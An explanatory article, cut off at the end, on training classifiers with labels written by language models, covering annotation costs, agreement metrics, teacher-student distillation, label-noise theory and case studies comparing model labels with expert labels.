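# Training on labels written by language models, and checking them with human experts

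## What it means for a language model to supply the labels

Machine learning depends heavily on labelled examples, texts paired with the right answer, or label, such as an email and the word "spam". A program learns from some of these pairs, and its makers test it on others. People once wrote nearly all the labels. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of them, and sometimes the texts too. Synthetic supervision means training or test data whose labels or texts came from a language model. This data costs little and is often good. But a dataset with many wrong labels looks just like one with few, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to know how it was made and who checked it.

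### Fifty thousand messages, sorted by hand

A telephone company might have 50,000 customer messages and want to sort each one into one of ten categories, such as billing, network faults and cancellations. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), an experiment with this kind of work, gives a typical example: "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?" That message clearly belongs under network faults. "You charged me for a line I cancelled in March" is harder to label because it could belong under billing or cancellations.

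So the company first writes guidelines (social scientists say "codebook") that define each category and specify how to label borderline cases. Annotators, the people who assign the labels, then try them out. For *Talk, Snap, Complain* (2025), a dataset of customer complaints, three annotators worked from written guidelines and 50 sample conversations. They labelled every dialogue independently, settled their disagreements in joint review sessions and refined the guidelines as they went. Settling a disagreement by discussion, or by asking a further expert, is called adjudication. The final labels form a reference set, which the company can use to score anyone else's labels. If the people who assigned the reference labels are qualified in the subject, these are called expert labels, though they can still be wrong.

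Human annotators normally disagree about some labels. *HINT3* (2020) collected the first messages that real users sent to three live chat systems, and its annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of them, largely because the category definitions overlapped. Better instructions can help a great deal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three PhD students label 100 political texts, rewrote the codebook, and had the students label the texts again. Their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though having seen the texts before may have helped. Some apparent annotator error therefore comes from gaps in the instructions, and those gaps remain when a language model is given the same instructions.

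Human labeling also costs money. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, assume that a trained assistant takes 45 seconds per text and earns $15 an hour. At that rate, labeling 50,000 messages takes 625 hours and costs $9,375, and having a second person label every message doubles both figures. Schemes with finer categories take longer. A business team spent about a year collecting 22,630 questions and sorting them into 381 categories for *A Financial Service Chatbot based on Deep Bidirectional Transformers* (2020).

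Human labels also often come with little information about how they were made. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 human labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers released guidelines for 34% of the tasks and reported on the annotators' training for 19%.

### Three ways to hand over the work

The most direct way is to have a language model label existing messages. The company puts its guidelines and one message into a prompt and asks for a category name, which becomes the model-assigned label. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no labelled examples, and few-shot prompting if it contains a handful. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) used language models to label about 70,000 support conversations from a fundraising platform this way, with separate prompts for the customer's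 tone and likely satisfaction.

Here the texts are real, with their slang and misspellings, and only the label can be wrong. Label errors can be random, meaning unrelated to the content of the text, or systematic, meaning they recur on the same kind of text. Pangakis and Wolken found a systematic error when they used GPT-4 to identify political speeches about immigration: at first it included any speech that mentioned a foreign country. At the telephone company, a model might file every message that mentions a price under billing, including questions about a new tariff. Labelling more messages does not average out a systematic error, and running the same model again will probably repeat it.

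A company with no messages yet, perhaps because its product is new, can start from the label instead. It prompts the model for "a message from a customer who wants to cancel" and stores the result under "cancellation". Nobody has to label the message, because the prompt already specified the label.

The generated text may not fit its label. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, asked an early model, GPT2-XL, for pairs of sentences at set degrees of similarity and checked 100 pairs themselves. Of the pairs that should have meant the same thing, 47% did. The model had paired "A man is playing the cello" with "The cello is playing the man." Text that fits its label may still not read like something a customer would write. The generated requests in *Generate then Refine* (2024) were often longer than real ones, which can be as short as "please freeze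 my account". The proportions of the categories may also be wrong. If the company asks for the same number of examples in each category, cancellations will make up a tenth of the data, however rarely customers cancel.

Finally, the model can write both the questions and their answers. It might turn a help page on refunds into the question "How long does a refund take?" and the answer "Five working days". The company can train a support assistant on such pairs, or test one with them, using the recorded answers as the answer key. *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022) produced pairs in two steps. A separate program picked a name or similar item from a passage as the answer, and a language model then wrote a question to go with it. *ZeroGen* scored the pairs for correctness using a strong model trained on human-written questions. The generated pairs scored between 13 and 31 out of 100, depending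 on how freely the generator chose its words, while human-written pairs scored 95.

Ye and colleagues used versions of GPT-2, which is tiny by present standards, so those scores don't show how well current models would do. The same errors are still possible, though. A question may have several good answers, or the passage may not support the recorded one. *Beyond Human Annotation* (2026), a survey of generated data for document processing, still lists hallucination (fluent statements without a basis) and the high cost of verification as the drawbacks. A false answer is especially awkward in an answer key, because the test then marks correct replies as wrong.

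### Scoring the labels on twenty messages

Suppose an expert and a model each sort the same twenty messages into three categories. The table's rows show the expert's labels, and its columns show the model's.

| Expert's label | Model: billing | Model: network | Model: cancellation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Network | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Cancellation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
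| Total | 11 | 8 | 1 | 20 |

The model and the expert agree on 9 + 7 + 1 = 17 of the 20 messages, which gives an accuracy of 17/20 = 0.85. Precision and recall measure performance on one category at a time. Precision is the share of the model's labels for that category that are correct. Recall is the share of the messages belonging to that category that the model found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which equals twice the number of correct labels in the category, divided by the sum of the model's and the expert's totals for that category.

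| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 9/11 = 0.82 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 18/21 = 0.86 |
| Network | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 14/16 = 0.88 |
| Cancellation | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the last column, (0.86 + 0.88 + 0.67) ÷ 3 = 0.80, so each category counts equally. Micro-F1 pools all the messages before dividing, which gives 2 × 17 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.85. When every message gets exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, and common categories dominate it. If the model had filed the second cancellation under billing too, micro-F1 would have fallen only to 0.80 but macro-F1 to 0.56, so macro-F1 is more useful for a company that worries about losing customers.

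Pangakis and Wolken report a real case of this. One of their classifiers, meant to pick out news headlines and posts that mentioned race, had an accuracy of 0.97 and an F1 of zero, because such texts were rare and it found none of them.

Kappa adjusts the observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance. If the model had assigned its 11, 8 and 1 labels at random, its expected rate of agreement with the expert would be (10/20 × 11/20) + (8/20 × 8/20) + (2/20 × 1/20) = 0.44. Kappa subtracts this rate from both the observed agreement and the maximum possible agreement, then divides the first result by the second: (0.85 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.73. This version is Cohen's kappa, which compares two labellers. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can compare more than two, and scores of 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for Cohen's kappa.

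Correcting for chance lowers the agreement score most when a category is rare. Suppose two people search the twenty messages for legal threats, and each marks one message, but not the same one. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90%. Chance alone would give (1/20 × 1/20) + (19/20 × 19/20) = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Nakamura and colleagues found a milder form of this in four of the 14 political science studies they repeated, where fewer than 14% of the texts belonged to the category in question. Their coders agreed on over 85% of the texts, yet alpha stayed below 0.45. Both raw agreement and the corrected score are therefore worth asking for. Even then, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that a single score doesn't separate the model's own mistakes from disagreement over texts that would divide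 careful people too.

### Teacher and student

Labels written by a language model are often used to train a second, much smaller model. The model that writes the labels is called the teacher, and the one trained on them is called the student. The teacher can already do the task the student is trained for.

People train a small classifier on a language model's labels, instead of having the model label everything, mostly to save money. Pangakis and Wolken calculated that GPT-4 would have cost $8,990 to label a collection of 6.2 million tweets. Having it label 1,000 tweets and training a small classifier on them cost about $15. This argument is weak for the telephone company's 50,000 messages, since the language model could label them all for about $73 at the same rate. It is stronger if millions of messages keep arriving.

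A student is also faster. The smallest students in *ZeroGen* had less than a two-hundredth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) of the largest generator, so they needed far less computing for each answer. A student can run on the company's own machines, even without an outside connection, so new customer messages don't have to leave the company. The sample that the teacher labelled may already have left, but running the teacher in-house as well avoids this. That has become realistic, since models that anyone can download did about as well as the best commercial ones in the tests by Nakamura and colleagues.

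A student cannot be expected to correct its teacher's systematic errors. Pangakis and Wolken warn that the student may magnify these errors, although in their tests, students trained on GPT-4's labels performed almost as well as those trained on human labels.

### How the practice began, 2021 to 2023

The figures from early studies describe models that are now outdated. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label texts for nine existing tasks, using few-shot prompts with one to eight labelled examples each. A label for a film-review sentence cost as little as $0.002, against an estimated $0.11 from a crowdsourcing service. Training a student model to the same performance cost 50% to 96% less with GPT-3's labels than with human ones, but human labels gave better results when the budget was ample. Wang and colleagues also had people redo GPT-3's lowest-confidence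 labels, an early version of a division of labour that is now common.

In February 2022 two groups generated training data without real texts or examples, starting from little more than the names of the classes. For film reviews, *ZeroGen* picked "positive" or "negative" at random, put the word into an unfinished sentence such as "The movie review in positive sentiment is:", had the model continue it, and saved the result under that label. It repeated this 200,000 times to build a training set. *Generating Training Data with Language Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) began its reviews with "Rating: 5.0" or "Rating: 1.0". Its system, SuperGen, generated many more texts than it needed and kept those to which the generator itself had given the highest average probability.

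Ye and colleagues also noticed that correct labels alone do not make good training data. When the generator always chose the most probable next word, over 99% of its reviews matched their label, but they were so alike that a student model trained on them reached only 74% accuracy on real reviews. When the generator sampled more freely, only 85% of its reviews matched their label, but the student reached 84% accuracy.

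A year later, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made the idea popular. The researchers had ChatGPT label 6,183 tweets and news articles zero-shot, using the codebooks they had written for their research assistants. They gave the same codebooks to crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. Two crowd workers chose the same label 56% of the time and two trained assistants 79%, while two runs of ChatGPT did so 91% of the time, or 97% with its randomness turned down. ChatGPT's consistency doesn't show that its labels are correct, because a model that repeats its own systematic errors is also consistent.

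The accuracy figures measure agreement with trained political science students, and only on texts where two of them had agreed with each other, which excludes the most disputed texts. Even so, when the yes-or-no question was whether a tweet from 2023 was about content moderation, ChatGPT got only 59% right.

Crowd workers were also a weak standard to compare models against. For *MG-ShopDial* (2023), a set of shopping conversations, two experts who tried out the labelling scheme reached a kappa of 0.633, and the crowd workers who then applied it reached 0.187. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead compared models with expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine. With plain prompts, four leading models of 2024 and early 2025 averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy.

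Models have improved since. On the seven studies where the three PhD students agreed most, the average alpha among the students was 0.61. Of the 13 models that Nakamura and colleagues tried, 12 had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. Crowd workers did clearly worse. But the students had no training in these tasks and worked from codebooks reconstructed from published articles, and Nakamura and colleagues say their results don't compare models with trained expert coders. Researchers still have to test whether a model can stand in for an expert on each new task, using statistics designed for that purpose.

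## Training a classifier on labels a model assigned to real text

When a teacher model labels 80% of texts correctly, a student model trained on those labels can be more than 80% accurate, or it can fail on exactly the texts its owner cares about. The result depends on which texts are mislabeled as well as how many.

### Errors that more data can wash out

Suppose the telephone company only wants to know whether a message is a complaint. Its teacher gives the wrong one of the two labels to a fraction r of the messages, at random, whatever their content. The company has no correct labels, so it scores its classifiers against the teacher's. A classifier with a true error rate of R disagrees with the teacher's label in two situations. Either the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which happens at a rate of (1 − R) × r, or the classifier is wrong and the label is right, at a rate of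 R × (1 − r). When both are wrong they match, since there are only two labels. The error rate that the company sees is the sum:

observed error = r + (1 − 2r)R

With r = 0.2, a classifier whose true error is 10% appears to have an error of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 26%, and one whose true error is 15% appears to have an error of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 29%. Both figures are far too high, but the better classifier still ranks first, as it does for any r below 0.5. At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so every classifier appears to have an error of 50%, and above 0.5 the ranking reverses.

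Training is largely a search for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the labels supplied. If the noise leaves the ranking of classifiers unchanged, training should find the same classifier, but it needs more examples. The noise has shrunk the gap between the two classifiers from five points to three, while the random variation between samples of messages is about as large as before. The number of messages needed to tell two classifiers apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so the company needs about (5/3)² = 2.8 times as many. With r = 0.4, the gap would be one point, and the company would need about 25 times as many. Model-assigned labels are so cheap that this can still be worthwhile.

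Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, showed that choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors tolerates label noise well. Neural networks train on smoother penalties instead, because an error count changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Manwani and Sastry found that squared error, one such penalty, tolerates only uniform noise, and that the others they analysed don't tolerate noise at all. Even so, accuracy on noisy labels can still rank versions of a network correctly in practice. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports a network trained with cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers, on images of handwritten digits with 36% label noise. Its accuracy on the noisy labels was linearly related to its accuracy on the correct ones, so the noisy labels alone would have been enough to tell when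 to stop training.

### Errors that the student learns

Now suppose the teacher labels every message correctly except sarcastic complaints, such as "Great, third dropped call this morning", which it labels as praise. If a tenth of all messages are sarcastic complaints, a student that labelled every message correctly would disagree with 10% of the teacher's labels. Training therefore favours a student that makes the same mistake as the teacher, however many messages the company collects. That student will get a perfect score if the company also tests it on the teacher's labels.

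Mathematical guarantees exist for noise that varies from text to text, but they are hard to use. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels still gives the right one if the best available classifier would make no mistakes on the correct labels. Nobody can check that condition without the correct labels. The guarantee also doesn't cover texts that the teacher gets wrong more than half the time, since the wrong label is then the usual one.

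Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the same limit as a sum. Write P for the true probabilities of the labels given a text, P_S for the teacher's, and P̂ for the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Then, approximately:

expected error of the student = KL(P ‖ P_S) + average of KL(P_S ‖ P̂)

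The first term is the teacher's distance from the truth, which more labels don't reduce. The second is the student's failure to reproduce its teacher, which shrinks as the number of labels grows. Random flips add to the first term too, because they blur the probabilities. But the student only has to pick the more probable label. Where the text settles the answer, a systematic error can change which label that is, while random flips can't if there are two labels and the flip rate is below one half.

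Real teachers make both kinds of error, and some of their systematic errors are large. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three language models on labelling political opinions. All three underestimated how common opposition to abortion was, by 24 to 40 percentage points, because they labelled too many texts "neutral". One of them, a Mistral model, had a false alarm rate of 60% for hate speech. None of the four prompt changes tested worked across all the models.

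The direction of the error can also depend on how the developer trained the teacher. In a 2026 survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues report that some older models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few messages as abusive, while others tuned for safety, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. Each model kept its tendency across datasets and prompts, so switching from one teacher to the other would reverse the direction of the student's error.

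### Studies in which model labels came close

Pangakis and Wolken ran the best-known test of the method, using the 2023 version of GPT-4. They took 14 yes-or-no tasks from five published social science projects whose human labels were stored in password-protected archives, so that GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers. For each task they trained the same small classifiers twice, once on 1,000 human labels and once on 1,000 labels from GPT-4, and tested both versions on another 1,000 texts with human labels. The median difference in F1 was 0.039 in favour of human labels. The classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels scored within 0.006 of GPT-4 itself.

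The small classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels also reproduced its tendency to give too many positive labels. GPT-4 had a median recall of 0.80 and a median precision of 0.51. BERT had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.50 when trained on GPT-4's labels, compared with 0.54 and 0.71 when trained on human ones. The two versions of BERT had similar F1 scores, but the one trained on GPT-4's labels missed fewer positives and produced more false ones. It may therefore suit screening for material that a person will read afterwards, but it would inflate a count of how often a topic occurs.

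The median also hides a wide spread. These are the F1 scores for six of the tasks, with BERT as the student:

| Task | GPT-4 itself | BERT on 1,000 human labels | BERT on 1,000 GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto sentences about the future | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Speeches about immigration | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| News items that mention gender | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| News items that mention race | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
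| Tweets that criticise a research paper | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| News items that mention political groups | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

For political groups, GPT-4's precision was only 0.30 and the student's fell to 0.21, so about four in five of the items the student picked out were wrong according to the human labels. Those labels deserve some suspicion too, because crowd workers in the same project produced both the human training labels and the test labels. A student trained on human labels could therefore learn the workers' peculiarities and score higher for reproducing them. This means the comparison somewhat favours human labels, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 0.28.

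Another experiment by Pangakis and Wolken bears on random error. They had GPT-4 label every text three times with some randomness in its output. It gave the same label each time for about 85% of the texts, and it was clearly more accurate on those. They then discarded the texts whose labels varied, roughly 250 of 1,250 per task, and trained BERT on the rest. The average F1 fell by only 0.004. The discarded labels were presumably the closest to random, and including them had done BERT about as little harm as the algebra suggests it should. The labels that did the damage on political groups must have been largely among those that GPT-4 gave all three times.

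A classifier can outperform the models that labelled its training data. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to find loaded wording in news sentences. Three fairly small open models labelled 64,712 sentences, and each sentence was given the majority label. Balancing the data across the political spectrum left 48,330 sentences, about twelve times as many as in BABE, a standard expert-labelled dataset for the task. The classifier beat each of the three models by 5% to 9% on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that is read the same way as kappa. On two expert-labelled test sets, it came close to or outperformed a classifier trained on human labels.

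The likely reason is that each teacher made errors the other two did not share. Voting removed many of those, and a large dataset averaged out much of what was left, but the shared errors remained. The student found more of the biased sentences than the classifier trained on human labels, but it also raised more false alarms and was less robust to small changes in wording. The labels still depended on human work, because each prompt contained up to eight expert-labelled examples, which a program chose for their similarity to the sentence being labelled.

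The newest favourable result comes from accounting. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired paragraphs from company accounts with paragraphs of the International Financial Reporting Standards, the rules that such accounts must follow. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 20,000 pairs as complied, not complied or not applicable, for about $60 in total. All three agreed on 11,161 pairs. Junior analysts supervised by two senior specialists labelled the rest.

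The researchers then trained a search model to search 39,404 candidate paragraphs for the ones a given rule governs. They trained it once on 4,930 pairs that all three language models had labeled relevant, and once on 1,616 pairs that the analysts had labeled relevant. The human labels gave slightly better results on rules that had appeared in training, but the model labels gave better results on new rules. In the better of two versions, the search put a relevant paragraph among its first 15 results for 48% of the new rules with model labels, compared with 32% with human labels. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every comparison.

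Akasukpe and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that unanimous model labels are a practical alternative to expert ones here. The test had only 25 new rules, so the difference between 48% and 32% is four rules, and a test that small would miss a real difference in either direction. The two training sets also differed in more than who labeled them, because the analysts saw only pairs on which the models had disagreed. The researchers' other use of the unanimous labels was less successful. Adding all 11,161 to the human labels used to train a compliance classifier raised its F1 only from 0.808 to 0.810. The classifier was tested only on disputed pairs, and it apparently learned little about hard cases from labels for easy ones.

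### Studies in which human labels won

Lu and Smith tried to find where the method fails. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets, using either the original human labels or labels from one of two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B (3 billion and 7 billion parameters). They repeated each training run five times. The table gives average accuracy, with macro-F1 in brackets.

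| Task | Human labels | 3B teacher | 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.84 (93.82) | 93.33 (93.31) | 92.95 (92.94) |
| Products, by category | 96.26 (96.23) | 66.05 (66.62) | 92.74 (92.88) |
| Political manifestos, by stance | 83.56 (79.38) | 66.02 (41.91) | 71.51 (60.62) |
| Tweets, hateful or offensive | 91.13 (75.24) | 86.86 (65.18) | 83.89 (56.53) |

The source of the labels made almost no difference on film reviews. On product categories, labels from the smaller teacher lowered the student's score by 30 points, and labels from the larger teacher recovered most of that loss. On the tweets, however, the larger teacher did worse than the smaller one.

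Macro-F1 fell further than accuracy on the manifestos and the tweets, the two datasets where some classes were much rarer than others. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the teacher and the student did worst on the rare classes. Students trained on model labels also stopped improving sooner as the training set grew, as the fixed first term in their formula predicts.

The students were also less stable. Classifiers trained on human labels gave 82% of the manifesto texts the same label in all five training runs, but students trained on the 7B teacher's labels did so for only 30%. For most texts, then, the label from a single student depended on the random starting point. Averages over several runs don't show this, so stability is worth checking separately if the student will decide individual cases.

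Lu and Smith tried two repairs on the 7B teacher's labels. Replacing the teacher's least certain labels with human ones left manifesto accuracy at 71%. When they instead prompted the teacher several times with different examples, and used a human label wherever its answer changed, accuracy rose to 82%, nearly the level of full human labelling. The second repair reduces the saving from using a model, because it needs several queries for each text and a person to label the unstable ones. Both teachers are tiny by today's standards, and Lu and Smith expect the problem to shrink as models improve. The figures show what happens with a weak teacher, but they don't measure how common weak teachers are.

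*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger teacher on an easier task and separated the effect of label quality from that of label quantity. The task was to decide whether a tweet contains concrete information about a cyber threat. Two annotators with security expertise labelled 2,000 tweets, reached a kappa of 0.89, and kept the 1,897 on which they agreed. Of these, 400 became the test set and 1,497 were available for training. The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B, scored an F1 of 0.92 against the experts' labels and then labelled a further 11,451 tweets. Choosing the teacher and labelling the tweets cost less than 70 cents.

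The researchers trained four small student models that had already been pretrained on a large amount of security text. With 1,497 labels from each source, human labels gave an F1 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than model labels. Using all 11,451 model labels, nearly eight times as many, against the same 1,497 human labels reduced that lead to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The test set contained only tweets on which two experts had agreed, and a fresh stream of tweets would include more doubtful ones.

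In this experiment, students trained on the human and model labels together scored lower than students trained on the human labels alone in three cases out of four. In the worst case, F1 was 0.932 with both sets of labels and 0.954 with the human labels alone. The model labels outnumbered the human ones by almost eight to one, so the students mostly learned to label text as the teacher did.

### Software flaws and attack techniques

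Most organisations face the question of whether model labels can extend a small expert dataset. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, examines it more thoroughly than any other work covered here. A CVE record is a short public description of a software security flaw. ATT&CK is a catalogue of techniques attackers use, such as stealing stored passwords or creating new accounts. Defenders want to know which techniques a given flaw makes possible, and there are hundreds of thousands of CVE records.

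Analysts working with MITRE, the organisation behind ATT&CK, had mapped 1,207 records by hand. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used 1,086 for training and 121 for testing. Their student model, again RoBERTa, covered 57 techniques, each of which occurred in at least five training records. Because one flaw can enable several techniques, the model produced a separate probability for each. Besides the two F1 scores, the researchers measured recall@5, which is how many of the analysts' techniques appeared among the model's five most probable ones. This measure suits a tool whose suggestions an analyst will confirm or reject.

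Records could already be labelled automatically using published tables that link types of flaw to types of attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy rejected this method after examining 39,156 records from 2024. The tables assigned a technique called path interception to 53% of the labelled records, including many to which it was irrelevant. A student model trained on these labels would have learned the structure of the tables, including their systematic errors.

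They turned to a language model and first tested it on expert-labelled records. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters reached a micro-F1 of 0.465 on a trial set of 30 records, but 0.392 on the full test set of 121. The student trained on expert labels had scored 0.407 on the full set, so relying on the trial set alone would have made the teacher look well ahead of its student when the two were about level. Changing the prompt made little difference on the trial set (0.02 for a smaller Qwen model), while moving from that model to the larger one added 0.13.

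The teacher then labelled 300 new records, of which 297 received at least one valid technique. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy added these to the expert training data and retrained the student. They reached three different conclusions over the experiments that followed.

At first the new labels appeared harmful. In a single training run, recall@5 fell from 0.683 to 0.633 and macro-F1 from 0.185 to 0.164. Because one run can mislead, the researchers repeated the comparison five times with different random starting points. The labels then appeared helpful, with average recall@5 rising from 0.641 to 0.670. This difference was more than twice its standard error, which met the test of consistency the researchers had set.

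Instead they had the teacher label 1,000 further records, kept 984, and trained students with 100, 300, 600 and 984 of them added, with five runs for each size. None of the sizes reproduced the gain. They also repeated the earlier experiment with the 297 records. The students trained with the added labels scored 0.670 again, but those trained without them scored 0.682 instead of 0.641, so the apparent gain had come from a baseline that was low by chance.

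The fault was in how the researchers chose which version of the student to keep. Training passed over the data 40 times, and the program saved a copy of the student, called a checkpoint, after each pass. It then selected the checkpoint with the best macro-F1 on the test records and reported that checkpoint's scores on the same records. Only 119 test records were in use at that point, and recall@5 varied between 0.62 and 0.70 across passes in a typical run. Each reported score therefore depended on which of 40 noisy macro-F1 scores happened to be highest. Three runs with identical data, code and random seed gave 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685, because tiny differences in the order in which a graphics processor added numbers changed which checkpoint was selected. The effect the researchers were looking for was smaller than the spread across these three runs.

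They corrected the procedure by setting aside a tenth of the expert training records to choose the checkpoint, and by using the test records only once, at the end. The averages over five runs were then:

| Training data | Recall@5 | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert records only | 0.673 | 0.410 | 0.177 |
| Expert records and 297 model-labelled ones | 0.655 | 0.404 | 0.169 |
| Expert records and 984 model-labelled ones | 0.651 | 0.427 | 0.151 |

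The added labels brought no reliable improvement. The falls in recall@5 are within the range of chance. The fall in macro-F1 at 984 records is larger than chance would readily explain, and it appeared again with a newer student model, ModernBERT. The researchers think the extra records improved the student's performance on common techniques, which slightly raised micro-F1, but worsened it on rare ones. The teacher's labels are consistent with this explanation. The teacher had found only 36% of the techniques that the analysts assigned, and this kind of training counts every technique missing from a record as a "no", so the student was learning from many false negatives.

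Some of the fall in macro-F1 may come from a longer list of techniques rather than worse predictions. Adding records lets more techniques pass the threshold of five examples, so the larger student chooses from a longer list, and macro-F1 averages over the whole list. If the list had grown from 57 techniques to 67, and the ten added techniques had all scored zero, macro-F1 would have dropped from 0.177 to 0.151 with no change on the original 57. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy acknowledge that the two lists differ, and regard this as part of the effect of adding labels. They also report that shortening the list more than doubled the score of a student trained on only 243 expert records, from 0.114 with the list held fixed to 0.282 with only the techniques those records covered. There is good evidence that the new labels failed to help. They probably also harmed the rare techniques, but this is less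 certain.

To test whether more records of any kind could still help the student, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy trained students on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the expert records, with the list of techniques fixed. Every measure rose at each step, so more data did help when experts had labelled it. Between 243 and 972 records, recall@5 rose from 0.556 to 0.673 and macro-F1 from 0.114 to 0.177. The last 250 or so expert records added 0.017 to recall@5, whereas the 297 model-labelled records lowered it by 0.018. Either of these small changes could be due to chance, but the steady rise over the whole range is very unlikely to be.

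The result applies to one teacher model that the researchers could run on their own machines, and to fewer than 1,000 added records. A stronger model might produce good enough labels. The analysts' labels are also an imperfect standard, because experts disagree about this task and a technique missing from a record may still be valid.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

Several of these studies report F1 scores for both the teacher and a student trained on human labels alone. Comparing these scores explains much of the disagreement. Pangakis and Wolken's scores are medians over the 14 tasks, with BERT as the student, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's are micro-F1.

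| Study and number of human labels | Teacher | Student on human labels | Student with model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangakis and Wolken, 250 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Pangakis and Wolken, 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Kurniawan and colleagues, 1,497 | 0.92 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, about 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40–0.43 (both sources together) |

A student classifier trained on a model's labels ends up close to its teacher, so the labels are worth using when the teacher is clearly better than a student trained on the available human labels. In Pangakis and Wolken's results, GPT-4's labels were much better for training than 250 human labels but slightly worse than 1,000. The same teacher can therefore be a good choice at the start of a project and a poor one later, once people have labelled more texts. The classifiers trained by Horych and colleagues are the exception.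 They outperformed their teachers, but they had three teachers with partly different faults and 48,330 sentences to learn from.

Problems usually start in the rare classes, where an overall score can hide them. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 messages to the telephone company contain a legal threat. A teacher finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other messages, or 2,970. Its accuracy is 97%, yet 77% of the messages it labels as threats are not threats. These false alarms tend to be near misses, such as "I'll be taking this further with your manager", so the student learns a wider category than the one in the guidelines. Pangakis and Wolken found that this was GPT-4's most common kind of mistake, as with the speeches that only mentioned a foreign country. If the false alarms were instead a random draw from ordinary messages, the student could still learn the right category, because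 most messages similar to each false alarm would be labeled correctly.

More labels help a classifier reach its teacher's level, but not go much beyond it. Kurniawan and colleagues raised F1 by 0.7 to 2.2 points by going from 1,497 model labels to 11,451, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy saw no reliable improvement from going from 100 to 984. If performance has stopped rising while the teacher's labels still contain many mistakes, the remaining mistakes are probably systematic, and the money is better spent on a different teacher, clearer guidelines or human labels for the affected texts.

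Before it buys labels in bulk, the telephone company can test whether the proposed teacher scores higher than a student trained on the human labels the company already has. The test needs a few hundred other messages that experts have labelled and that are kept out of training, since 30 were too few for Bonhomme and Dulaunoy. The company scores both models on these messages, category by category. If the teacher does better than the student on billing but worse on cancellations, it can label the billing messages while people continue to label the cancellations.

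## Datasets the model writes from scratch, and their errors of style

For a product with no customers yet, the telephone company has no real messages on which to test a teacher, so it needs a language model to write the messages as well as the labels. Some of the messages won't fit their labels. The larger problem is that generated messages resemble each other much more than real ones do, and a student can learn to recognise the model's writing instead of the customer's request.

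### From a definition to a training set

The company starts with the kind of category definitions it would give human annotators. Its definition of "cancellation" might include messages from customers who threaten to leave unless the price comes down. It puts each definition into a separate prompt and asks the model for a matching message.

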